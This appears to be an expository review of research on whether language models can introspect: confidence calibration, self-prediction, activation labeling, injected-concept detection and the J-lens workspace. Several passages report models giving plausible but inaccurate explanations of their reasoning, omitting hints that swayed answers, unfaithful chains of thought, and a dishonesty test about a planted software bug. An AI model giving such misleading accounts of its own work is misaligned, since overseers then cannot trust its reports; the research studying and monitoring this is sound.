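A model may find it easier to recognize its mistakes on a task that it is good at. To allow for this, psychologists use a measure called meta-d′. It takes the pattern of confidence that someone shows and works out how good an ideal observer would have to be at the task to produce that pattern. They then divide it by d′, which measures how good the person actually is at the task:

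M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 on the task and a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75, so its confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers. A ratio of 1 means it reflects all of it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a ratio above 1 means confidence also reflects information that did not contribute to the answer. This can happen when a person notices a slip just after answering.

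*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′ for AI systems whenever possible, partly because a popular alternative makes it hard to compare models of different ability. It also acknowledges recent evidence that the M-ratio depends more on ability and overconfidence than psychologists had thought.

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli applied this method to four models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Each model's results differed substantially between four areas of knowledge, so a single score for a model could be misleading.

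There is also some doubt about whether meta-d′ suits such questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) argues that it is not well defined for open-ended questions, because d′ assumes a choice between two alternatives. The study instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once the confidence is known:

share of uncertainty removed = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

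In the example above, this is 0.11 bits divided by 0.88 bits, or about 12%, so confidence that separates 80% from 40% still leaves most of the uncertainty about any single answer unresolved. For the overconfident model, the result is 0%.

### How Claude recognizes a familiar name

In the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also examined what determines whether it answers a factual question. They found features that are active by default and favor declining to answer. When a question contains a name that Claude recognizes, "known entity" features suppress these default features, and Claude answers.

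Claude can therefore say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for known names during the question about Batkin, Claude made up a sport for him.

The features that recognize a name are separate from those that retrieve facts about the person. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude recognized his name, which suppressed its tendency to decline to answer, even though it could not recall any of his papers.

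This is evidence that an internal signal affects whether Claude treats a question as one it can answer, and that the signal isn't just a side effect of finding the answer. But the signal tracks familiarity. Singh and colleagues point to a similar problem in research on people, whose apparent insight into their own memory can come from a feeling of familiarity rather than access to the memory itself.

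Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that tests of a model's confidence measure whether it knows that an answer is correct, not whether it knows which operations produced the answer. For example, Claude could be rightly certain that 36 + 59 is 95 and still wrongly claim that it carried a 1.

### Three sources of a correct report

Suppose a user asks a model how sure it is about the capital of Mongolia, and it correctly says that it is very sure. It could have arrived at this answer in three ways:

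- **Reading a current state.** The model's activations strongly favor one answer, and the model uses this to judge how sure it is.
- **Recalling a learned fact about itself.** The model learned in training that it is good at capitals.
- **Inferring from the question.** Capitals are common trivia, so a language model will probably know this one.

Experiments can help show how a model produced a report about its processing, which the report's wording can't show. If the model reads a current state, changing that state should change the report even when the text stays the same. If it recalls a learned fact, the report may stay the same when an experimenter alters the process the report describes. If it infers the answer from the question, other models given the same text should do about as well.

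A single report can also combine all three. The model might start from what it has learned about capitals and adjust its confidence based on how strongly it favors an answer.

### Can models report how they weigh a decision?

Plunkett and colleagues designed an experiment in which a model can't infer the correct report from common sense. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options in each decision differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total score:

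score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and a is its value for that option. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 50 for ceiling height. If two condos are identical except that A has one more unit of floor area and B has one more unit of ceiling height, A loses 80 points and B gains 50, so Macbeth picks B. Since the weights are random, a model can't guess them from what people usually want in a condo.

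The training data consisted of 5,000 choices, 50 for each character, and contained no mention of the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make another 50 choices per character and estimated the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision for a character and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how closely the reports matched the weights in use:

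| Source of the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after more training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The near-zero results in the first row confirm that common sense was little help. The models also could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations. For the additional training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

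The reports are useful but far from exact. Those with a correlation of 0.54 account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and those with a correlation of 0.74 account for about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

#### Weights that nobody trained into the model

The additional training also improved reports about 100 new characters. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. This test is closer to ordinary processing, because nobody had trained the models to use particular weights for these characters.

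But common sense is again a possible explanation. A model's ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would want can affect its choices, and the model can use the same ideas to guess its weights. An outsider with similar ideas might guess the weights too. The model may also have improved partly by learning to express weights as numbers.

#### Remembering a preference or observing a decision?

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Causal bypassing could explain the result if training on Macbeth's choices separately taught the models to describe his preferences. Singh and colleagues agree that the models may have retrieved a stored fact about themselves instead of monitoring a decision.

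Even if a model's report of how much weight it gives a feature comes from the process that makes its choices, the report describes a lasting preference, not a step in a particular calculation. A person can know that they care about high ceilings without knowing how they compared two apartments yesterday. An experimenter could test whether the report also follows the calculation by changing a model's activations so that it gives ceiling height more weight in one decision, then checking whether its report changes too.

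### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

If a model has privileged access to its own processing, it should be able to report some things about itself more accurately than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues found an advantage of this kind in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict features of the answers they would give, such as the second character of a reply, without writing the reply. The models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on examples of that behavior.

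The simplest explanation is self-simulation, in which a model works out its answer internally and then extracts whatever the question asks for. If a user asks for the second character of its answer to 36 + 59, Claude could calculate 95 and reply "5". It could do this without knowing that it estimates the size of the sum and finds the last digit separately. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would be privileged access, but they don't accept that it shows a model representing its own processing.

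The limits that Binder and colleagues found fit this explanation. Their models often failed to predict features of long answers, which a model probably can't simulate before it starts writing. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or follow-up question would influence them, and the training didn't clearly improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

#### Comparing nearly identical models

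A model may also predict itself better than another model does simply because the two have different habits. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including nearly identical models. Some differed only in their random starting values, and others were the base and assistant versions of the same model.

They studied grammar and word prediction in 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. These subjects have the advantage that researchers can measure the model's actual preference directly. For a pair of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", it is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to them:

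direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the models which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly the models favored each answer. If a model has special access to its own preferences, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

More similar models predicted each other better, but being the same model gave no additional advantage. The correlation between a model's own answers and what it directly preferred never exceeded 0.25 on the grammar pairs used for this comparison. The models did well on the grammar questions, so a failure to understand them doesn't fully explain the result.

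The choice of examples made the test stricter. For grammar, the researchers used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a model can't show special self-knowledge on questions that every model answers the same way. They also tested word prediction on nonsense and random sequences of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree. They again found no advantage for a model predicting itself.

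These models had not been trained to predict their own behavior, so the result does not contradict the advantage Binder and colleagues found after training. But it suggests that differences between the models could explain part of that advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

#### Why the cost of the comparison matters

In their work on sampling temperature, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which requires that no outsider can do as well as the model with the same amount of computation. An advantage over one other model would not be enough to meet it. Their reason is that there is little point in asking the model if an outside evaluator can learn the same thing with as little computation.

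By this standard, the reports in the Macbeth experiment are hard to judge. As Singh and colleagues note, an outsider can estimate the weights by watching the model make choices. Plunkett and colleagues measured the weights this way, using 50 choices per character, and averaged ten of the model's reports. A fair comparison would give an outsider about ten choices and test whether the resulting estimate was worse than the model's reports.

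### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models can learn to describe their internal processing, and whether they describe themselves better than other models do. They first ran standard experiments on a model to find the correct answers, then used these to train "explainers" on three tasks:

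- Describe which kinds of text activate an internal feature. If Tokyo, NYC and Paris activate it, the answer could be "city names".
- Predict what happens after a change to the activations. If the model is completing "Paris is the capital of", would it change its answer when some of its activations come from the same sentence about Rome?
- Predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed.

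The model under study stayed the same, and the explainers were either different models or a trained copy of it. So when a model "explains itself" here, the trained copy is describing the original.

For the first task, Li and colleagues inserted the feature's vector into the explainer's input as though it were a word. The table shows how well different explainers described features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column measures agreement with reference descriptions. The second measures how well the explainers' descriptions of whole activations predicted which text would produce similar activations. Both scores are out of 100.

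| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained after aligning its activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B explained it. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well. The 70B model also improved considerably after the researchers taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from having similar activations, which also fits the grammar results for nearly identical models.

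Li and colleagues call this privileged access. Singh and colleagues think the advantage arises because every model already calculates with its own kind of activations, while another model has to learn to translate them. They see no evidence here of a separate ability to introspect.

The training matters a great deal on the other two tasks, which the researchers ran on Qwen3 8B. A prediction had to state correctly both whether the answer changed and what it became:

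| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Effect of changing activations | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint results come closest to an explanation of ordinary reasoning. Roughly half of the hints in the test changed the answer, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training largely corrected this error, which resembles the failure to mention hints in many of the studies described earlier.

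Self-simulation could again explain why Qwen did better than Llama. A trained copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Llama can do the same, but its answer will sometimes differ from Qwen's. Neither needs a record of how the hint influenced the original reply. The comparison also can't show whether a close relative of Qwen would do equally well, because it includes only these two trained models.

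A model that accurately predicts whether its answer would change without a hint can help a user find out whether the hint mattered, however it makes that prediction. But the prediction doesn't describe the steps that led from the hint to the answer.

### Can models label their own activations?

Some researchers have tested self-knowledge by having models classify text according to their own activations. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea from neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a live measure of it.

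The researchers choose a direction in the model's activation space and measure how far each sentence's activations extend along it. They label the sentences high or low on this measure and give the model some of the labeled examples. The model then has to label new sentences. The prompt never includes the activation values, so correct labels could mean that the model has some internal access to its activations.

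But the labels may also reflect something in the text. Ji-An and colleagues used sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, and one of their methods looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates the wrong actions from the others. A sentence about telling a crying baby that you hate her would then usually get a different label from one about telling her that you love her. After a few examples, a model could infer that the labels are about morality and predict them from the text alone.

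Singh and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by shuffling the moral labels before looking for a direction, so that the new direction no longer corresponded to morality. The labels still described something real about the model's activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues also tested the other kind of direction that Ji-An and colleagues had used, which follows the largest differences in the activations. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the model has processed them in context, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. This finding addresses a possible defence of the original result, that models can read some directions and not others. Ji-An and colleagues propose that models can monitor only a limited "metacognitive space",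 and a direction learned from shuffled labels might lie outside it.

#### Labels for competing beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used labels that seem harder to guess from the text. They gave models false statements that conflict with what the models have learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They then measured how strongly each model's activations represented "Paris" and "Rome" as it answered.

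To score each belief, researchers copied activations from the answer into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe what those activations represented. They then counted how often "Paris" or "Rome" appeared in the result, averaged over layers and steps. After seeing 30 labeled examples, the model had to predict which of three groups each belief's score fell into.

Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anyone had made a false claim. These are the accuracies for each model and belief:

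| Belief and model | Model's own predictions | Classifier that sees two names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| False belief, Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| Correct belief, Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| False belief, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that a predictor can reach the same accuracy without any access to how the model handled the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties, such as how common a name is, may be enough to reach it. But the classifiers had an advantage, with about 450 training examples to the models' 30, so the comparison doesn't show that the models relied on the names.

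Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model then predicted a higher score for the false belief. They took this as evidence that its predictions depend on its internal state. However, the injection may have changed how the model represented the names. If the model was inferring the score from "France" and "Rome", strengthening "Rome" internally would change that inference too.

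These tasks can't distinguish a model's access to its own activations from an inference based on the text, so the results don't show that models lack such access. The same problem affects experiments in which models try to change their activations on purpose. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model could raise its score just by noticing which sentences scored well and writing more like them. One way to separate the explanations is to have a different model write the sentences, because the first model then can't have chosen them by consulting its own activations.

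### How much does the original computation add?

With training, models can report information that exists only in their activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues either added a fixed random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it, and trained the model to report which they had done. The model learned to answer correctly even though the text contained no clue. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also trained models to report low-level internal signals. The components used for these reports partly overlapped with those used to report anomalies.

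Oldfield and colleagues then asked how much such access helps with a question about ordinary behavior. A user describes a conflict from their life, asks whether they were in the wrong, and hints at the answer they want. When the model gave that answer, the question is whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

To answer this, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights for the same model and activated them only after the original conversation had ended. The result, which they call a monitor, works much like a model answering a question about its own earlier reply. It could use everything the model had computed during the conversation.

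They also trained monitors on altered versions of the conversation that kept its meaning or its exact words. The model processed these versions afresh, so its original activations were no longer available. Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a random case where the hint changed the answer higher than a random case where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the monitor had to work with | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 4 31B |
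|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, no training | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Exact words, repackaged as one message | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Exact words, with an added instruction at the start | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Access to the original activations consistently helped a monitor judge the hint's influence, but it improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014. The monitor could get most of the information it needed by processing the words again.

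An outsider might still do worse, because the same model processed the altered conversations and probably reacted to them in similar ways. But a model that correctly reports a hint's influence could be reconstructing its reaction from the text, relying little on any trace of the original reaction.

The original activations were notably more useful for conversations where paraphrasing the question changed the model's behavior. In these cases, the meaning of the text is a poor guide to what the model did, so a monitor can gain more from the computation that took place.

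## Why can a model detect anomalies without knowing its ordinary reasoning?

A model can detect an anomaly by comparing its activations with those that the context would normally produce. This comparison doesn't require information about the model's ordinary methods, such as how it adds numbers or solves problems, so a model could detect every injection and still lack that information.

### A detector that gives the same answer for two methods

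A toy model can illustrate this, although nobody has found such a simple circuit in a real language model. Suppose the model has two activations at the end of an addition problem, and the context predicts that they will be (2, 2). A detector measures the distance d between the actual activations h and the predicted ones m:

d = √((h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)²)

It answers "yes" if d is greater than 2. The model can add numbers in two ways. Carrying digits leaves the activations at (3, 2). Estimating the size of the sum and separately finding its last digit leaves them at (2, 3). An injection of "bread" adds (4, 0) to the activations.

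| What happens | Activations | Distance | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | (3, 2) | 1 | No |
| Estimate and last digit | (2, 3) | 1 | No |
| Carrying, with "bread" injected | (7, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| Estimate and last digit, with "bread" injected | (6, 3) | 4.1 | Yes |

The detector is right all four times, but its answer doesn't depend on which method the model used. If the model also reports that it carried a 1, that report must come from something other than the detector.

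A lower threshold wouldn't help, because both methods are equally far from the prediction. If one were slightly further away, a lower threshold could separate them, but the detector would then raise a false alarm whenever the model used that method. A detector that never raises false alarms outputs "no" for every ordinary calculation, so its output can't show which calculation took place.

The model might still have that information, since (3, 2) and (2, 3) are different activations, and another component could compare the two numbers to identify the method. But the detector's success isn't evidence that such a component exists.

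The real evidence carriers and gates in Gemma 3 27B are more complicated than a measure of a single distance, and the model detects some concepts far more often than others at the same injection strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies three more directions that each trigger detection in a different pattern. One of these directions runs from casual to formal language. The internal signals behind a "yes" may therefore contain some information about what changed, and might differ slightly between two ordinary methods. But those differences could make the model's explanation more accurate only if they reached it, and a plain "no" doesn't convey them.

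### How much information does each report need?

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. Naming one of n equally likely concepts takes log₂ n bits, so naming one of the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald injected takes about 9.7 bits.

Detection often provides much less than one bit of information. Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and a model reports 20% of the injections and makes no false claims. Each answer provides about 0.11 bits on average, because after a "no" there is still a 44% chance of an injection.

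An explanation of a calculation also has to state what caused what. If a model lists 92, 5 and 95 as numbers it computed while adding 36 and 59, the list doesn't show whether the 92 helped produce the 95. With k steps in a known order, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs in which the earlier step might have influenced the later one. Four steps have six such pairs, so specifying the links takes six more bits if each link is equally likely to be present or absent. If each step also came from a list of 821 equally likely concepts, the full description would take about 45 bits (4 × 9.7 + 6).

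These figures are only illustrative, because real steps and links are not equally likely. The comparison mainly shows how little information a model needs to pass a detection test. The amount of information can't be the whole obstacle to reporting ordinary reasoning, since a model can easily write an explanation containing hundreds of bits. If a model had only two ways to add and used them equally often, identifying the method would take one bit, the same as a perfect detection, but the anomaly detector wouldn't provide that bit.

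### Does training reward accurate explanations?

Preference training compares written replies. Claude's explanation that it carried a 1 is clear and familiar, and it fits the correct answer. A rater who saw only the text would have no reason to mark it down, and might prefer it to an accurate explanation that mentioned a rough estimate and a memorized last digit. This training can therefore make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

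This argument is an inference from how the training works. Its best support is that models improve when researchers do train them on answers checked by experiment. For example, after Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way, it became far better at predicting how its answer would change without a hint. The untrained model's failure therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit, although self-simulation could explain the improvement.

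Even systems that researchers build specifically to describe activations can have this problem. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model turns an activation into an English description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards a close reconstruction, which researchers measure as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

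Anthropic's autoencoders score about 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a description has enough information to identify the activation, not whether it is true. You can find a library book by its shelf number without learning its argument. The developers keep the descriptions readable by starting from summaries of the preceding text and penalizing large departures from that style, but this doesn't check their accuracy either.

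Some of the descriptions do pass a separate test. One indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, but it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

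### An explanation comes after the calculation

When a user asks how Claude got 95, the calculation is already over. Claude processes the question as new tokens and writes the explanation one token at a time. Its attention heads can read stored results from the earlier tokens, but the explanation doesn't have to use them, because Claude can produce a convincing one from the text "36 + 59 = 95" and general knowledge of arithmetic.

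Detection often has an advantage because the state the model has to report is still present when it answers. In Lindsey's experiment, for example, the injection continues while the model answers. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested detected injections that had ended before the question.

Later computation can also recover a concept that was injected earlier. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Claude only while it read the user's message. They began its reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and Claude went on to name the right concept in 54% of cases. Switching off a selected 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers lowered the rate to 9%, while switching off randomly chosen heads did not reduce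 it. The selected heads appear to carry information about concepts from earlier tokens to later ones.

Claude could therefore use traces of an earlier calculation when it explains an answer, but this doesn't establish whether it does. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors judged a hint's influence almost as well after reprocessing the conversation as with the original activations, so a model may often gain little from consulting the originals.

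### Does the calculation ever reach a form the model can put into words?

Some processing may affect a model's answer without the model being able to report it. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this by looking for something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its specialized processes at once.

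They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model writes at that token and later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of earlier and later numbers. They averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual word scoring lists the words that the activation tends to make the model say. The logit lens skips the multiplication, so it works less well in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently.

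Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of the activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, it contains meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

#### What Claude can report from its J-space

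When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "soccer" just before Claude wrote it. After they swapped the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

They also tested concept vectors made with Lindsey's method, splitting each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But swapping one concept's inside part for another's put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part. The outside part's effect fell to zero when they prevented it from affecting the J-space.

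Similarly, in the injection experiments, the J-space part of a vector accounted for nearly all of Claude's ability to name the concept. But Claude's reply already claimed that it had detected a thought, so these experiments measured only naming and can't show whether noticing an injection also depends on the J-space.

#### What Claude can do without it

One experiment included a form of anomaly detection, although the anomaly was in the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed a question about the passage. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when the passage included a French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

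Claude could therefore detect a change of language while misnaming the main language. This resembles the difference between noticing an injected thought and naming it. However, the swap changed only two directions in the J-space, and other J-lens vectors might still have encoded the change.

Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To continue it correctly, Claude had to track how many characters were in each line. It broke its lines in about the right place even though no numbers appeared among the top J-lens words. Changing the J-lens vectors for numbers did not affect where the lines ended. But when asked how long a line was, Claude answered "46", and the J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions in the text. Replacing the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65".

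The question therefore brought a quantity into the J-space that Claude could otherwise use without the J-space. But the correct answer describes the text, and anyone could get it by counting the characters, so it doesn't show how Claude counts them or that Claude consulted the process it uses for line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token. They kept the vectors for words that Claude was about to write, so that they would not simply block its answer. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. On questions that required combining two facts, its accuracy fell from almost perfect to near zero at the strongest setting. In its plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic also lists grammar and simple recall among the abilities that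 don't involve the J-space.

Suppression affected Claude's performance on grade-school math problems much less when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude could then store intermediate results in the text instead of the J-space. This fits METR's finding that written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to reach the answer.

#### Does the J-space contain reasoning steps?

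Some intermediate results do appear in the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens although it isn't in the prompt or the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, across 50 questions with one unstated step.

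The J-lens can also show several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, reached the top at about 79%, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Experiments that changed activations at those depths confirmed the order.

Some ordinary reasoning therefore does take a form that the model can put into words. But even a complete list of 21, 42 and 49 would leave out how Claude performed each operation. Claude could compute 21 by carrying digits or by combining an estimate with a last digit, and 21 would appear either way. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens treats the J-space as a collection of separate concepts. The J-lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate to each other.

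The layer at which a step happens also limits what a later explanation could retrieve. When a model processes a later token, each layer can read only what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. If the clearest representation of 42 appears 79% of the way through the layers, only the last fifth of them can read it directly when the model explains its answer. Earlier layers may contain weaker traces of 42, and the model can also calculate it again. Still, this limit gives some reason to expect that the last steps of a calculation are harder to retrieve than the first.

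The method assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can't directly represent a procedure such as "estimate the sum and find its last digit". Swapping small numbers also often failed to change the answer. Claude may calculate with these numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space in a way that the J-lens misses. A word's absence from the J-lens results is therefore weak evidence that Claude can't report the corresponding step.

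#### Available information can still go unreported

Even when the J-space contains a relevant word, the model may leave it out of its explanation. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens just after the prefilled choice. Claude still argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases, and it never returned to the option it had preferred.

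A model can also report a concept without using it properly in its reasoning. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the J-lens to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a continually updated state instead of using attention. Their edits could often change which concept a model named. But when the concept was an intermediate step towards an answer, the edited model often gave the concept itself instead of the answer. For example, if an edit replaced Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, a typical error would be to answer "Mexico" instead of "Spanish". Most of these models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to Claude.

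Researchers can sometimes use J-lens readings to find a mismatch that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish faithful from unfaithful chains of thought in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 74% across five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing and about 65% for the best alternative on each model. The activations contain some information about whether the written reasoning is faithful, but a separate classifier extracted it after training on labeled examples, so this is not evidence that the models themselves can report it.

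The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two leading proponents of global workspace theory, draw a similar distinction in a commentary described in The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. They think the J-space meets their requirement that information be widely available, but see only early signs of self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether the J-space represents the model's own states, as the second-order condition requires, or only makes ordinary information more accessible.

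### Could the two abilities share machinery?

Detecting anomalies and explaining ordinary reasoning may still be related. Detecting injected concepts and naming them are positively correlated when the concepts are injected at a middle or late layer, and Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that naming uses some of the same representations as multi-step reasoning. If detection also uses them, improving either detection or explanation might improve the other.

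Some evidence supports such an overlap. Macar and colleagues studied a direction in Gemma that separates well-detected concepts from poorly detected ones. A concept's position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.605 with a measure of how easily the concept can be put into words, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the concepts identically. So it's plausible that easily expressed concepts are also easier to detect, but the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

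Training and other changes to a model can also improve both detection and naming, but the usual scores exaggerate how closely the two are linked. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, the share of injections that it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. This combined score rose because Gemma detected more injections. The share of detected injections that it named correctly fell from about 43% to about 38%.

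Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a model can use the same representations to describe a situation and to act in it. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections about ethical principles when someone interrupts a task with a question. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and Claude had to report on the work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

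Training a model to say something about a situation can therefore change how it processes that situation. Training a model to explain its reasoning might then make the explanations more accurate by changing the reasoning to match them. However, the reflections were about what Claude should do, and the experiment didn't test whether Claude could describe how it had reached an earlier answer.

The most suggestive evidence that models monitor their ordinary processing comes from a test by Gurnee and colleagues. They told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the J-lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. Neither model showed "damn" when told to think about the concept. Claude may have detected its failure to suppress the thought, although nobody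 had altered its activations. But the instruction itself could also have produced the word. Suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successful trials to compare.

Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma could detect injections and whether its explanations of its ordinary reasoning mentioned hints that had changed its answers. The bias vector that greatly improved detection also made Gemma less likely to mention the hints. This is evidence against a single ability that improves both kinds of report, although the explanations also became shorter.

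A stronger test would measure both abilities in many models, using calculations whose steps researchers had established independently. With ten models, the correlation between the two scores would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a correlation that high could arise because more capable models do better on both tests. Researchers could avoid this problem by changing a component that contributes to detection and checking whether the accuracy of the same model's explanations also changes, while its performance on the underlying task stays the same.
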